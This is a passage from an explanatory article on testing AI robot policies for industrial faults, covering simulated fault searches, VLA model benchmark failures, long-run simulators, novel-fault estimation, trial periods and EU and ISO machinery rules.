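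The benefit of the second stage is less clear. Kim used the trials to train a model that predicts failures, and scored it on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Adding the second stage raised the score from 0.754 to 0.780. The paper gives 0.754 both for the first stage alone and for an even search with as many trials as the two stages together, so the gain may come partly from more data.

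Engineers could vary the length of the bracket, the height of any burr on its edge and the amount of oil on the feeder track. The search might then show that the robot handles brackets up to a millimetre too long, becomes unreliable at two and jams at three. Testers would then know to make physical brackets about two millimetres too long. But the search can vary only what somebody has included in the simulation, so it would miss failures caused by oil on the track if nobody had thought to include it.

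Kim also tested seven vision-language-action models on the 68 scenes, and none ever succeeded. One was a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 that had scored 97.65 per cent in a different simulator after training on that simulator's tasks. Kim concludes that academic test scores do not predict readiness for industry.

That conclusion is right as a warning, but the experiment is weak evidence about how well the models would cope with industrial faults. The models failed even in the 20 scenes with normal lighting and standard objects, so their failures in the difficult scenes can't be attributed to the difficult conditions. The trained GR00T model was trained in a simulator with different graphics, objects and physics from the test, whereas a manufacturer would normally fine-tune a model on its own station before deploying it. The models are also older than GR00T 2.

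Kim's scores for these models show a danger of combining several measures into one. The trained GR00T model scored 49 out of 100 without ever picking up an object, mostly because it hit nothing and finished quickly. Kim's actual pass mark avoids this by requiring a model to meet a separate threshold on each measure. But one threshold limits the average cycle to 1.1 times the normal duration, so a robot that pauses to examine suspicious parts could fail.

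### Faults that build up

Most simulated tests reset the scene after each attempt, so they miss problems that build up over repeated attempts. One bracket dropped behind the press does no harm, but the tenth might block the tray.

*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulator from the company Holiday Robotics, tests robots on seven industrial tasks that run for hours without a reset. The tasks include tending a press, loading totes onto a conveyor, seating parts in holders and sorting parcels by barcode. The simulator records each job, such as moving one part through the press, and leaves everything where the robot put it. It counts completed, failed and unfinished jobs, and logs violations such as a hand in the press while the ram is away from its rest position.

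Long runs make small failure rates easier to see. If jobs are independent, a robot that succeeds at 95 per cent of them has only a 36 per cent chance of completing 20 in a row, while one that succeeds at 99 per cent has an 82 per cent chance. But each job in a long run starts from the state that earlier jobs left behind, so the developers count a whole run as one observation. A single run of a thousand jobs may reveal many problems, but it is a poor basis for the failure limits calculated above.

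The seven tasks cover normal work. The simulator can trigger events during a run, such as stopping and restarting a belt, so testers could presumably schedule a wrong part or a stalled feeder in the same way. They could then check whether the robot holds back parts it made before the fault became obvious, if the test keeps a record of those parts.

Holiday Robotics has not yet compared policies on these tasks or checked the simulator against measurements from a physical robot. It tested the scoring rules for six tasks on 32 scripted movements with known correct results, and after corrections the rules scored all of them correctly. AI models were less reliable judges, and most accepted an upside-down tote when asked to assess a whole run. A factory that automates its scoring should therefore test the scorer on runs with known errors before using it to evaluate the robot.

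Simulation can make a policy look worse or better than it is. In an example that Abuelsamen cites, one policy succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts at a task and in 47 of 50 on the real robot arm. A manufacturer that relied on the simulation would have rejected a good policy. With faults, accepting a bad policy is the more dangerous error, and it can happen because a simulated jam contains only the signs that its programmers included. If a wrong bracket always looks slightly too long in the simulated image, the robot can learn to spot it by its length, even though the real bracket differs mainly in the noise it makes. HolidayFactory simulates touch and motor heating, which most simulators of this kind leave out, but even a detailed simulation of the feeder may produce no sound.

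Simulated results are most useful for choosing physical tests. If a robot fails a test in simulation, testers can try the same test on the real machine, but success in simulation doesn't justify skipping the physical trial.

### The fault nobody listed

The worst fault may be one that nobody thought to list, as with the missing cables in Pohang, so a robot can pass every induced test and still ruin a batch the first time something new happens.

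A factory can estimate the size of this problem, though no test can remove it. Under a statistical rule by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of events so far. If a factory has recorded 40 faults and six kinds have appeared only once, the next fault has about a 15 per cent chance of being a new kind. The estimate depends on complete records and stable conditions, so a new supplier or a refurbished feeder would make it too low.

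The list also doesn't need to be complete for the robot to be safe. Nearly all unfamiliar faults call for the same response, which is to stop safely, hold back recent work and call someone. To do that, the robot only has to recognise that conditions are no longer normal, which is what the secret faults test. But people who know the machine chose those faults, so a fault that surprises everyone is likely to be stranger than any in the test.

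Restricting the conditions in which the robot works makes surprises less likely. GS and colleagues test a policy under many combinations of sensor and movement errors, and approve only those combinations in which its plausible failure rate is low enough. A factory could similarly approve particular suppliers, materials and temperatures. The robot could then reject any box of brackets with an unknown barcode, without having to identify what might be wrong with them. But each restriction causes extra stops, and it works only if the robot or the machine can detect when the restriction no longer holds. For example, a barcode check would not detect that a supplier had put the wrong brackets in a correctly labelled box.

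The factory can also begin with a trial period in which an experienced operator watches the robot and someone inspects every part. Ten shifts give 4,800 cycles. A fault that occurs once in 2,000 cycles has a 91 per cent chance of appearing in that time, but one that occurs once in 50,000 has only a 9 per cent chance. Trial periods therefore catch the more common faults, and they let the factory record how the operator deals with them.

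Kim recommends that, once the trial ends, the factory track the robot's success rate over the last 100 cycles, with a warning if it falls by 5 per cent and a more serious alarm if it falls by 10. This would catch a worn gripper or a misaligned camera, but not a box of wrong brackets that the robot loads perfectly. To catch that, the factory needs a check on the product that doesn't depend on the robot, such as measuring one pressed part from every lot of 60 before the lot moves on. Even an unforeseen fault that affects every part could then spoil at most about an hour's work.

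### What the rules require

Safety rules for robots mainly aim to prevent injury. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part on the robot and another on its installation in a work cell. The standard covers matters such as guards, emergency stops, and limits on speed and force near people. A robot can meet these requirements and still load the wrong brackets. Kim thinks the previous edition, from 2011, gave limited guidance on checking learned policies. The 2025 edition covers the reliability of safety functions in more detail, but it still focuses on protecting people.

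The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Machines that reach the market before that date must comply with the old directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). The regulation sets health and safety requirements for machines, including their software and any AI they contain.

The EU changed its rules on AI in machines in July 2026. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), machines no longer fall directly under the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These concern AI that performs a safety function, such as a camera system that detects people or a device that prevents collisions, so they would not normally apply to a policy that only loads brackets.

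Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, advises that manufacturers must carry out risk assessments based on current technical standards even before official standards for AI in machinery exist. Two trade-union officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the change leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure. A *Joint industry position* asked the Commission to delay the regulation's assessment procedures for AI systems by at least 24 months.

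Competence becomes a legal matter when mishandling a fault could hurt someone. If a robot might restart the press while a mechanic is clearing a jam, the manufacturer has to address that danger in its risk assessment, and induced-fault tests would be useful evidence. But neither ISO 10218 nor the Machinery Regulation requires anyone to show that a robot can recognise a bad batch or hold back the right parts. A buyer who wants proof of that has to require it in the purchase contract, specifying the faults, the number of trials and the pass marks.
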